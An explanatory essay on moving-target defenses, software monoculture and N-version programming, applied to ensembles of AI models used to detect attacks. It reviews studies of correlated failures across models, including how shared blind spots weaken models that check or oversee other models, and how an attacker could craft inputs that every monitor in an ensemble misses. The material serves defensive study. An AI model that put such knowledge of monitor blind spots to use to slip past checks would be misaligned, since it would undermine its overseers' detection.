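Evans and his co-authors analysed programs that repeatedly re-randomize themselves, a form of moving-target defense, and found that the benefit depends heavily on the type of attack.

| Type of attack | How it works | Benefit of re-randomizing |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a flaw that the randomization does not affect, such as an error in a website's logic | None |
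| Deputy | Gets the program itself to apply its secret transformation to the attacker's data | None |
| Brute force or entropy reduction | Guesses the secret, or makes many guesses work at once | At most doubles the time needed |
| Probing | Learns the secret, then attacks | Helps only if the secret changes between the two steps, often a fraction of a second apart |
| Incremental | Learns the secret one piece at a time | Can be large |

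The model of incremental attacks, such as the byte-by-byte guessing that Bittau's team used, assumes a four-byte secret. If the secret never changes, the attacker needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, and 514 on average. If it changes every *m* probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes before the next change. For values of *m* up to 256, the chance of doing so is the number of ways to choose 4 items from *m*, divided by 256^4.

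| Secret changes after | Chance of finding it in time | Average probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 50 probes | 1 in 19,000 | 930,000 |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million |
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion |

Evans and colleagues considered changing the secret every 50 or 100 probes ineffective because the attacker's chance of success still soon exceeds 90%. That seems a little harsh, since with a change every 100 probes the attacker needs about 250,000 attempts to reach 90%, which gives a defender far more chance to notice than 1,024 would. Evans's team also thought that changing the secret every few requests would usually add too much overhead, although one system they cite changed its secret every tenth of a second and ran 14% slower on average. Changing the secret after each crash defeats the attack by Bittau's team, but it would not stop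 an attacker who found a way to probe without causing crashes.

Network-level moving-target defenses change how outsiders reach a program rather than the program itself. For example, they may change a machine's network address, so that an attacker's map of the network goes out of date. In *Characterizing Network-Based Moving Target Defenses*, Green, MacFarland and colleagues identify seven properties that determine how well such defenses work, and use them to assess four systems. The limits that Evans's team found for programs probably apply to networks too. Changing a website's address does not fix a flaw in the site, and an attacker can find the new address because ordinary visitors must be able to find it. Address changes are better suited to machines that outsiders have no reason to contact.

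In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell built two mathematical models of such a defense, and both indicated that some settings leave the protected system less secure than before.

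## When does variety lower risk, and when does it raise it?

When each site runs a different variant, an attack rarely compromises every site but more often compromises at least one. This variation does not by itself reduce the average number of sites compromised. Running several variants on the same input can reduce the number of successful attacks, by an amount that depends on how often the variants fail together.

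### Five sites, five variants

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of beating any given variant. If five sites all run the same variant, the attack beats all of them or none. If each site runs a different variant, and the attack's success against one doesn't change its chances against another, the probabilities are as follows.

| Sites lost | Same variant everywhere | Five different variants |
|---|---|---|
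| None | 90% | 59% |
| 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 2 | 0 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.045% |
| All 5 | 10% | 0.001% |

The chance of losing every site falls from 10% to 0.1^5, or 0.001%. The chance of losing at least one rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The average share of sites lost is 10% either way.

If the harm adds up, like the cost of reinstalling infected laptops, variety doesn't change the average cost. Variety helps when losing every site at once is worse than losing the same number one at a time. Hospitals in a region can take in each other's patients when one loses its computers, but not when they all do. If harm grows with the square of the share lost, for example, five variants cut the expected harm by 72%.

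Variety raises risk when one breach is enough to do the full damage. If the five sites hold copies of the same customer database, the thief needs to breach only one of them, and variety quadruples his chances of doing so. The same is true of five offices on a network where access to one gives access to the rest.

Both figures move back towards 10% if attacks transfer between variants, and with perfect transfer the five variants behave like one. A rare variant may also be breached less than 10% of the time, because common products attract more attacks, which is part of what the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) calls the "monoculture penalty". If each of the five variants were breached only 2.1% of the time, the chance of at least one breach would be back at 10%, and the average loss would be much lower than before.

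But defenders have to divide their attention too. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. If divided attention raised the chance of beating each of the five variants from 10% to 15%, the average loss would rise by half and the chance of at least one breach would reach 56%. The chance of losing all five would still be under 0.01%.

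The same post argues that two systems are little better than one, because biological diversity comes from millions of different genomes. That seems too dismissive when the main fear is losing everything. If each variant has a 10% chance of failing and the two fail independently, adding the second cuts the chance of total loss from 10% to 1%.

### The Air Force's identical desktops

Geer, lead author of the 2003 report against Microsoft's dominance, also argued in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) that the richest ecosystems are the most diverse, and that farmers who plant monocultures need ever more energy and fertilizer to sustain them. A few years later, the US Air Force decided to do roughly what he had warned against by having all its new desktop computers run virtually the same versions of one operating system and one set of applications.

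At the Air Force's request, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University brought together experts in October 2007 to consider the security risks. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three classes and reaches a different conclusion about each.

| Attack | What it exploits | Identical machines | Varied machines |
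|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake by whoever set up the machine | Safer, because experts can check one setup thoroughly | More setups to get right, so more mistakes |
| Technology | A programming or design error in the software | One attack works on all of them | One attack works on some of them |
| Trust | The trust that machines on the same network place in each other | Fewer different flaws to enter by | The attacker picks the weakest machine and moves on from there |

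Geer's case for variety holds for technology attacks, such as Windows worms. Birman and Schneider's case for uniformity rests mainly on configuration attacks, which the workshop's participants believed to be the most common. They had no data to confirm this, though the report suggests that the National Security Agency might have some. In trust attacks, one breach is enough, as in the previous example, and the report considers variety itself a danger.

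The workshop recommended going ahead with identical desktops but adding randomization. It advised the Air Force to move quickly from Windows XP to Vista, which had address randomization, to press its suppliers to randomize their applications too, and to restructure its networks so that machines trust each other less. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, conclude more generally that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a very sensible defense.

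The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because machines with identical settings can still differ in memory layout. Variety also matters more as the settings improve, because attackers who no longer find configuration mistakes will look for programming errors instead. Geer acknowledged in ACM Queue that it is a "head-scratching question" whether making all computers alike helps or hurts security.

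The workshop report describes the limits of the combination. Randomization often turns an intrusion into a crash, which is a poor outcome for a military command system that has to stay up. It also doesn't protect against flaws in a shared standard. For example, two browsers from different companies may both be vulnerable to an attack that uses a JavaScript feature exactly as specified.

For AI defenders, the equivalent would be to use the same well-tested permissions, alarm thresholds and logging rules at every site, and to vary only the model. A site that fine-tunes its own model and chooses its own permissions takes on the configuration risk as well.

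### Two models on the same input

With an ensemble, the question is how often all the models miss the same attack. For two models with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the answer is

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *r* is the correlation coefficient between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and 1 if the models miss exactly the same attacks. The formula is just the definition of *r*, rearranged.

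If each model misses 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. If the models are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. With *r* = 0.5, the share rises to 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. With *r* = 1, it is 10%, because the second model catches no attacks that the first misses.

If two models each miss a share *p* of attacks and their misses have correlation *r*, the second catches a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of the attacks the first misses. With *p* = 10% and *r* = 0.5, that is 45%. The share is similar for more accurate models, rising only to 49.5% if each misses 1% of attacks and *r* is still 0.5. Both models would then miss about 50 attacks in 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. For a given *r*, assuming independence underestimates joint misses by a larger factor when the models are more accurate.

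A low *r* is not always reassuring either. Suppose one model misses 2% of attacks and the other misses 20%, including all of the first one's misses. The weaker model catches nothing that the stronger one misses, yet *r* is only 0.29, the highest value possible with those miss rates. Evaluators should therefore report how often both models miss the same attack, as well as *r*.

### Any alarm, majority or unanimity

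With three models, the site also has to decide how many must flag an input before it counts as a threat. In the table, each model misses 10% of threats and flags 5% of harmless inputs. The right-hand columns assume that the three models give the same answer on half of all inputs and answer independently on the other half, which gives *r* = 0.5 for every pair.

| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, *r* = 0.5 | False alarms, *r* = 0.5 |
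|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 5.05% | 9.6% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 18.6% | 2.5% |

Because threats are usually rare, even a small percentage of false alarms can create a lot of work. For example, three independent models might check a million inputs, of which 1,000 are threats. If any one model can raise an alarm, the site misses one threat but must handle about 142,000 false alarms. A majority rule misses 28 threats and produces about 7,200 false alarms. If all three models must agree, there are only about 125 false alarms, but the site misses 271 threats.

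The best rule depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A tool that looks for software flaws can often test each finding by trying to trigger the flaw, so following up every alarm is practical. But an error rate of 14% is too high for a filter that blocks customers' requests.

Majority voting is the only one of the three rules that reduces both kinds of error, but it loses much of its advantage when the models fail together. At *r* = 0.5 it still makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single model, although it lets through 6.4% of threats, more than twice as many as with independent models.

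### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

For critical software such as flight control, engineers considered having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs written this way do not necessarily fail independently, though many had assumed they would if the teams never spoke to each other.

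Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that teams might write for the task that would fail on input *x*. Pick two of these programs at random, separately. On that input, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), so for any one input the failures really are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next. Averaging over all inputs gives

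P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is positive unless every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in practice. When it is positive, separately written programs will fail together more often than independence predicts.

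They illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Seeing one coin land tails makes it a little more likely that the 60% condition holds. In the same way, when one program fails, the input is more likely to be hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

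The gap can be far larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every version handles the same 99% of inputs correctly. The rest are of four kinds, on which a randomly chosen version fails between 10% and 70% of the time. On average, one version fails on 0.58% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs. In the example they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many, so adding the second version prevents only about a third of the failures.

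These are averages over the usual mix of inputs. An attacker can choose the inputs and would send the hardest kind every time, on which both versions in the example fail together 49% of the time.

A version's own failure rate doesn't show whether adding a second version will lower risk. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a pair of emergency cooling pumps that each fail to start 10% of the time. If that is because one emergency in ten is severe enough to stop every pump of that type, the second pump adds no protection. If each pump has a 10% chance of failing whatever the conditions, both fail only 1% of the time. Test records for single pumps would look the same in both cases.

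Shared difficulty also raises the number of versions a system needs. Eckhardt and Lee used a hypothetical pattern of difficulty that they thought realistic, in which the average program failed on two in 10,000 inputs. Under that pattern, a majority vote needed 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs failed independently.

Majority voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three programs chosen at random fails on it 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as programs are added. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, reliability was best with seven programs and declined after that. The same problem arises when AI models share a blind spot. If each of three models independently has a 60% chance of missing some unusual kind of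 attack, majority voting lets through 65% of those attacks, while a rule that acts on any single alarm lets through 22%.

Separate development can still improve reliability. In an experiment with 27 separately written programs, described by Littlewood and colleagues, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. Yet groups of three that voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were still considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to how reliable any particular group will be.

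### Choosing versions with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all work in the same general way, and any differences between them arise by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a project manager makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard for method A may then be easy for method B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

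P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If each method is strong where the other is weak, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose attacks come in two equally common kinds, and models of types A and B have opposite strengths. Assume that the models fail independently on any given attack.

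| | First kind of attack | Second kind of attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A misses | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Type B misses | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Two type A models both miss | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| One of each both miss | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

If the models' misses were independent, either pair would have a 1% miss rate. Two models of the same type do worse than that, and the mixed pair does almost three times better, although every model in the table has the same overall miss rate.

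Even when mostly the same inputs are hard for both methods, mixing them still helps a little. Littlewood points out that choosing both versions from a single population is the worst case, all other things being equal. More exactly, a mixed pair can never do worse than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, but it can do worse than the better of the two. If A misses 1% of every kind of attack and B misses 20%, two A models both miss 0.01%, while a mixed pair misses 0.2%. A site with one excellent supplier may do better to buy a second version from it than to add a much weaker model for variety.

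Doing better than independence is possible in theory, but Littlewood and Miller do not claim that it is easy. An ensemble that acts on any single alarm needs only one version to work. For some systems of this kind, Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide methods among versions. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that worked without conditions nobody could check in practice.

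Ghanem adds that the covariance between two systems' failures cannot be negative if one underlying kind of difficulty makes inputs harder for both. Two language models that both struggle with longer and more tangled programs will not compensate for each other's failures on those programs, even if different developers trained them. Evaluators can estimate Ghanem's ratio of joint failures by comparing how often a checker misses flaws written by a particular model with how often it misses flaws planted independently.

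### How far training can reduce joint error

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study mathematically whether one supplier could train several models that rarely fail together, using only the data it already has. Their main example is a person who applies for a loan at several banks, each of which uses a model trained on the same data. They focus on the chance that every model is wrong about the same case. For defenders, this is the chance that an attack gets past an ensemble in which any one model can raise the alarm.

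In the ideal case, each of *k* models is trained on its own full-sized dataset. If each model has a probability *q* of being wrong about a given case, all *k* are wrong with probability *q*^*k*. Whether a supplier with a single dataset can come close to this depends on why the models fail.

Sometimes models miss an attack because their training data contains no example of it. Suppose one example in 10,000 is of a rare type of attack, and the supplier has 10,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that none of them is of that type, and every model trained on them may then miss it, however many the supplier trains. To reduce that chance to 1%, the supplier needs about 46,000 examples, and for 0.1% about 69,000. Cohen et al. prove that in the worst case some increase of this kind is unavoidable. A few models cannot cover the gap by guessing, because an accurate model can flag only a small share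 of the cases it knows nothing about. Real models sometimes recognise a new attack because it resembles a familiar one, so the worst case will not always apply.

At other times the fault comes from random choices made during training, such as the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. If most seeds lead to the right answer on a case and a few lead to the wrong one, training several models with different seeds makes it unlikely that all of them are wrong.

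The proof needs the training method to be stable in a particular sense. With the same seed but a fresh dataset, the model must give the same answer on any given case with probability at least 1 − ρ. If the method is also wrong less than half the time on that case, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

P(all *k* wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)^*k*

With *q* = 5%, ρ = 0.0001 and three models, the limit is 0.13%. This is about ten times the 0.0125% that three separate datasets would give, but much better than a single model. Stability produces variety here because, if changing the data rarely changes the answer, most of the remaining errors must come from the seed, which the supplier can redraw as often as it likes.

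The data needed for that stability grows roughly with 1/ρ², so ρ = 0.0001 could require tens of millions of times as much data as ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to divide the data and train each model on a separate part, unless the supplier needs stability for other reasons. Each model then trains on less data, but the models' errors on any given case are independent. For two models, they show that this gives a better worst-case guarantee than training one model on all the data and using it twice. They do not compare it with training two different models on all the data, which is the more obvious alternative for a defender.

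These results also concern a case fixed before training begins, but an attacker who can test the finished models may be able to search for cases that all of them get wrong.

Sharing a base model has the same effect as shared difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Suppose a base model is equally likely to turn out good or bad at catching a certain attack, and that fine-tuned copies of a good base miss the attack 1% of the time, while copies of a bad one miss it 19% of the time. Three copies would all miss it 0.1% of the time if their bases were trained separately, but 0.34% of the time if they shared one base, because a bad base would affect all three.

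## How often do different AI models fail on the same cases?

Different AI models fail on the same cases much more often than they would if their errors were independent. Combining them still removes some errors, and voting usually helps more with a mix of models than with several copies of one model. The measurements discussed here come from programming, multiple-choice tests, hiring and forecasting. None involved looking for attacks, so they show how alike the models are in general, not how many intrusions a mixed set would miss.

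### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the experiment with 27 separately written programs that Littlewood and his co-authors discussed. Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

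Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

However, the programs' failures were not independent. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), compared with the 127 times expected if failures were independent. On some inputs, eight programs failed.

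The programs probably failed on the same inputs partly because the students found the same parts of the problem difficult. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar. Some engineers had proposed testing safety-critical programs by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output whenever the two agreed. The shared failures cast doubt on this popular shortcut, because two versions with the same fault would agree on the wrong answer and pass.

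### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write, run and correct programs. It used 23 models in five agent tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests.

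Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The team then took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell by two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group.

Both results are possible because most of the joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form an obtuse triangle, so they sometimes rejected points that fit.

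The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. If a group of three contains only one of these programs, the other two outvote it. If it contains two or three, the group fails on all 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 5,406 (31%) contain at least two, so the average would be about 131 failures per group, which is the figure the team measured.

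| | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures in a million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Average without the worst program (calculated) | 173 | 123 |
| Share with no failures at all | 56% | 68% |
| Failures in the worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Much of the improvement in the average comes from one very poor program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Voting is good at correcting a program like that, because the other two programs in its group are nearly always right, but it helped much less with the shared mistake. A single program had a 37.5% chance of containing that mistake, and a group of three still had a 31% chance of failing because of it. If every program had failed independently at its measured rate, the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures in a million instead of 131.

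Whether failures are independent is therefore a separate question from whether voting helps. Knight and Leveson's experiment tested only independence, as they pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The ratio of actual to expected joint failures can also mislead, because one very poor program can lower it sharply. The ratio was about 10 for the students and 3.7 for the coding agents, which makes the agents look more independent. But about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected among the agents' programs involve their one very poor program. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 31 and at least 419 actual joint failures remain, so the agents' ratio is above 13.

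A site that treats any disagreement as a warning would do much better than one that takes a majority vote. It would miss the 419 inputs only if all three programs shared the blind spot, as in 816 groups (4.7%). The extra warnings would have been rare in this experiment because the programs agreed on nearly every input. AI detectors that judge ambiguous cases would disagree more often.

The 200 acceptance tests were unlikely to catch the shared mistake, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A buyer who tries several products on a few hundred typical cases could also find no faults, even if the products all fail on the same rarer cases.

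### Twelve models and 224 problems

Ron and his co-authors tested a single specification, and one awkward piece of geometry largely determined the result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, leaving out those that nearly all or almost none of an earlier set of AI-written programs had solved. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, from prompts that asked for a direct solution, step-by-step reasoning or something unconventional.

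The team discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then formed groups of three and five from the rest. A program or group counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To judge whether this was a good result, the researchers calculated how much voting would have gained if the failures had been independent:

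effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected with independent failures

Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the possible gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. The next table shows how that fraction changed when the members of a group had something in common.

| What the members share or vary | Three programs: same | Three programs: different | Five programs: same | Five programs: different |
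|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The choice of model matters most. For all twelve models, voting worked better when the other members of the group came from different models. Asking the same model five times gave only about a quarter of the gain expected from five independent programs.

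Mixing models did not beat the best single model, however. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had a reliability of 0.98 alone, while the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five, but this did not make up for the pair's weaker starting point. With five programs, one pair of weak models did slightly worse than the average of its two members.

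This is a reason not to add weak models to a majority vote, but it doesn't rule out all combinations. The researchers chose the best single model using the same problems they scored it on, but a buyer has to choose in advance. They also tested only voting. At a site that acts on any single alarm, a second model that is worse overall can still help if it catches some attacks that the first one misses. The twelve models did not include the largest ones available, so the figures may differ for the models that security companies now use.

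#### Hard cases and hidden similarities

The team also checked whether programs failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Its similarity score is 0 for independent failures and rises as failures coincide. The score averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Most of that increase could come from the larger number of edge cases, because the scale depends on the number of tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, and two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on 21.

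The researchers read roughly 650 faulty programs and found another reason for caution. Programs that fail on different tests can share the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They were supposed to work out from a grid's layout whether values were connected, but they relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions. They failed on different tests because they made this mistake in slightly different ways. An attacker who understood the mistake could probably construct an input that defeated most of them.

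### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Multiple-choice tests allow comparisons among many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
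|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail on the same cases. A filter that can only block or allow an input has just one way to miss an attack, so for filters the measure would always be 100%. It is more informative for tasks with many possible wrong answers, such as explaining a security alert or writing a patch.

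Shared mistakes also affect models that check each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grading model received inflated scores, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the team controlled for models sharing a company or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each answer. If the trend continues, buying better models would reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for a second model to catch.

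Nogueira's team found the reverse in programming, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. The type of task may explain the difference. Weak programmers, human or AI, often make the same simple mistakes. In one contest problem, 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly came from four models, and the strongest models avoided the error. On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, strong models may mainly miss questions with one very tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would also make strong models appear to fail together, since they would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. It is therefore unclear whether better AI defenders will share more blind spots or fewer.

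#### A high correlation that proves little

The most striking figures seem to come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

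But the method produces high correlations by itself. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors on a question therefore contain the same outcome. Take two forecasters whose estimates have nothing to do with each other or with what happens. If 40% of the events occur, the outcomes have a variance of 0.24. If each forecaster's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.25, their variance is 0.0625, and the correlation between the two sets of errors is

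0.24 / (0.24 + 0.0625) = 0.79

That is about as high as Spiro's figures. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of exactly 1. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but this comparison is fair only if the human figures were calculated the same way. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness. These are also older models, so the study provides little evidence about current ones.

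### How much agreement is too much?

Any claim that models fail together "too often" assumes a baseline rate at which they would fail together if they had nothing special in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the choice of baseline can determine the result.

The simplest baseline uses only each model's accuracy, so it doesn't account for differences in difficulty between questions. As Eckhardt and Lee described, if some questions are harder than others, even models with no training in common will fail together more often than expected from their accuracy alone.

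Jo and colleagues therefore used a baseline that includes difficulty, borrowed from the statistics of school exams. It estimates the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

P(correct) = Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. The researchers fitted this formula to much the same leaderboard data Kim's team used and looked for any correlation it left unexplained. Much of the excess that Kim's and Goel's methods find disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

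However, the formula has to estimate how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have nothing special in common, because any question they all missed counted as difficult. Their similarity emerged only when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models being compared share it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent, so no purely statistical test can settle whether models fail independently.

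In the Hugging Face data, which cover hundreds of mostly open models from many developers, the researchers found a pattern that difficulty could not explain. The models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families rather than their strengths in particular subjects. The HELM models were too similar for the researchers to tell whether they had such a pattern.

#### Which findings survive the objection?

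Ron's team read the programs and saw the wrong circle in the code, so identifying this mistake does not depend on a baseline. Many other programs used the right circle, which shows that the task was not beyond AI models in general.

Nogueira and colleagues admit that their baseline ignores differences in difficulty between the tests for a problem, so readers can't tell from their figure of 0.44 how much of the shortfall comes from hard tests and how much from similar models. Their comparison between single-model and mixed-model groups is more reliable because both faced the same problems. Difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the single-model groups achieved 0.27 of the possible gain and the mixed-model groups 0.44.

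Kim's 60% and 42% are easier to question because their baseline assumes that wrong answers to a question are equally likely to be chosen. People who have never met often fall for the same trick answer, and models may too. The team's hiring simulation has a similar problem. Twenty employers each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its list. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the lists had been random. Some of those applicants may have been rejected everywhere because they were poorly qualified, in which case the models agreed because they were right.

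The reason two models fail on the same attacks matters when a site decides what to add next, though it does not change how many attacks already get past both. A different kind of tool may catch an attack that is hard only for language models trained on similar data, but another supplier will not help if the attack is hard for every possible detector. Comparing only language models cannot show which kind of attack it is, just as Jo's team could not see what OpenAI's models had in common by studying only those models.

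### Which differences lead to different failures?

**Prompts and languages.** Changing the prompt is easy but barely reduces shared failures. Even an explicit request for an unconventional solution made almost no difference in Nogueira's experiment. Changing the programming language helped slightly more, but a model that misunderstands a problem's geometry can make the same mistake in any language. In the experiment by Ron's team, programs in Pascal, Python and Rust failed on the same 419 inputs.

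Using models from different suppliers reduces shared errors, but not reliably. After adjusting for other factors, Kim's team found that models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM the difference was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The team estimated that two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers there about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

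Results can still differ a lot between suppliers. None of the 11 accepted programs that Codex wrote for Ron's team failed on any input, while every other agent tool produced some faulty programs. When two faulty programs came from the same tool, they failed on exactly the same inputs 65% of the time, compared with 55% when they came from different tools.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models built on the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 points more often, a slightly larger increase than for models from the same company. But buyers often cannot check a model's lineage. On HELM, a Google model called text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought both models would have had almost no variety in their errors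 on these questions, despite using two suppliers.

#### Comparing models by their writing

If labels are unreliable, a buyer might compare the models' outputs instead. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested whether models' ordinary writing can predict which of them will fail on the same cases. The researchers had 38 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, then measured how much one model's text helped a program compress another's.

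Let *C*(*x*) be the compressed size of text *x*, and *C*(*xy*) the compressed size of *x* and *y* joined together. The distance between the texts is

[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

For example, suppose two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately. If they compress to 1,900 bytes together, the distance is (1,900 − 1,000) / 1,200 = 0.75. If they have more patterns in common and compress to 1,500 bytes together, the distance is 0.42.

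This distance also depends on which characters the models use and how often. To remove that effect, the researchers scrambled the order of the bytes in each answer, measured the distances again, and subtracted the part of the original distance that was predictable from the scrambled texts. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text.

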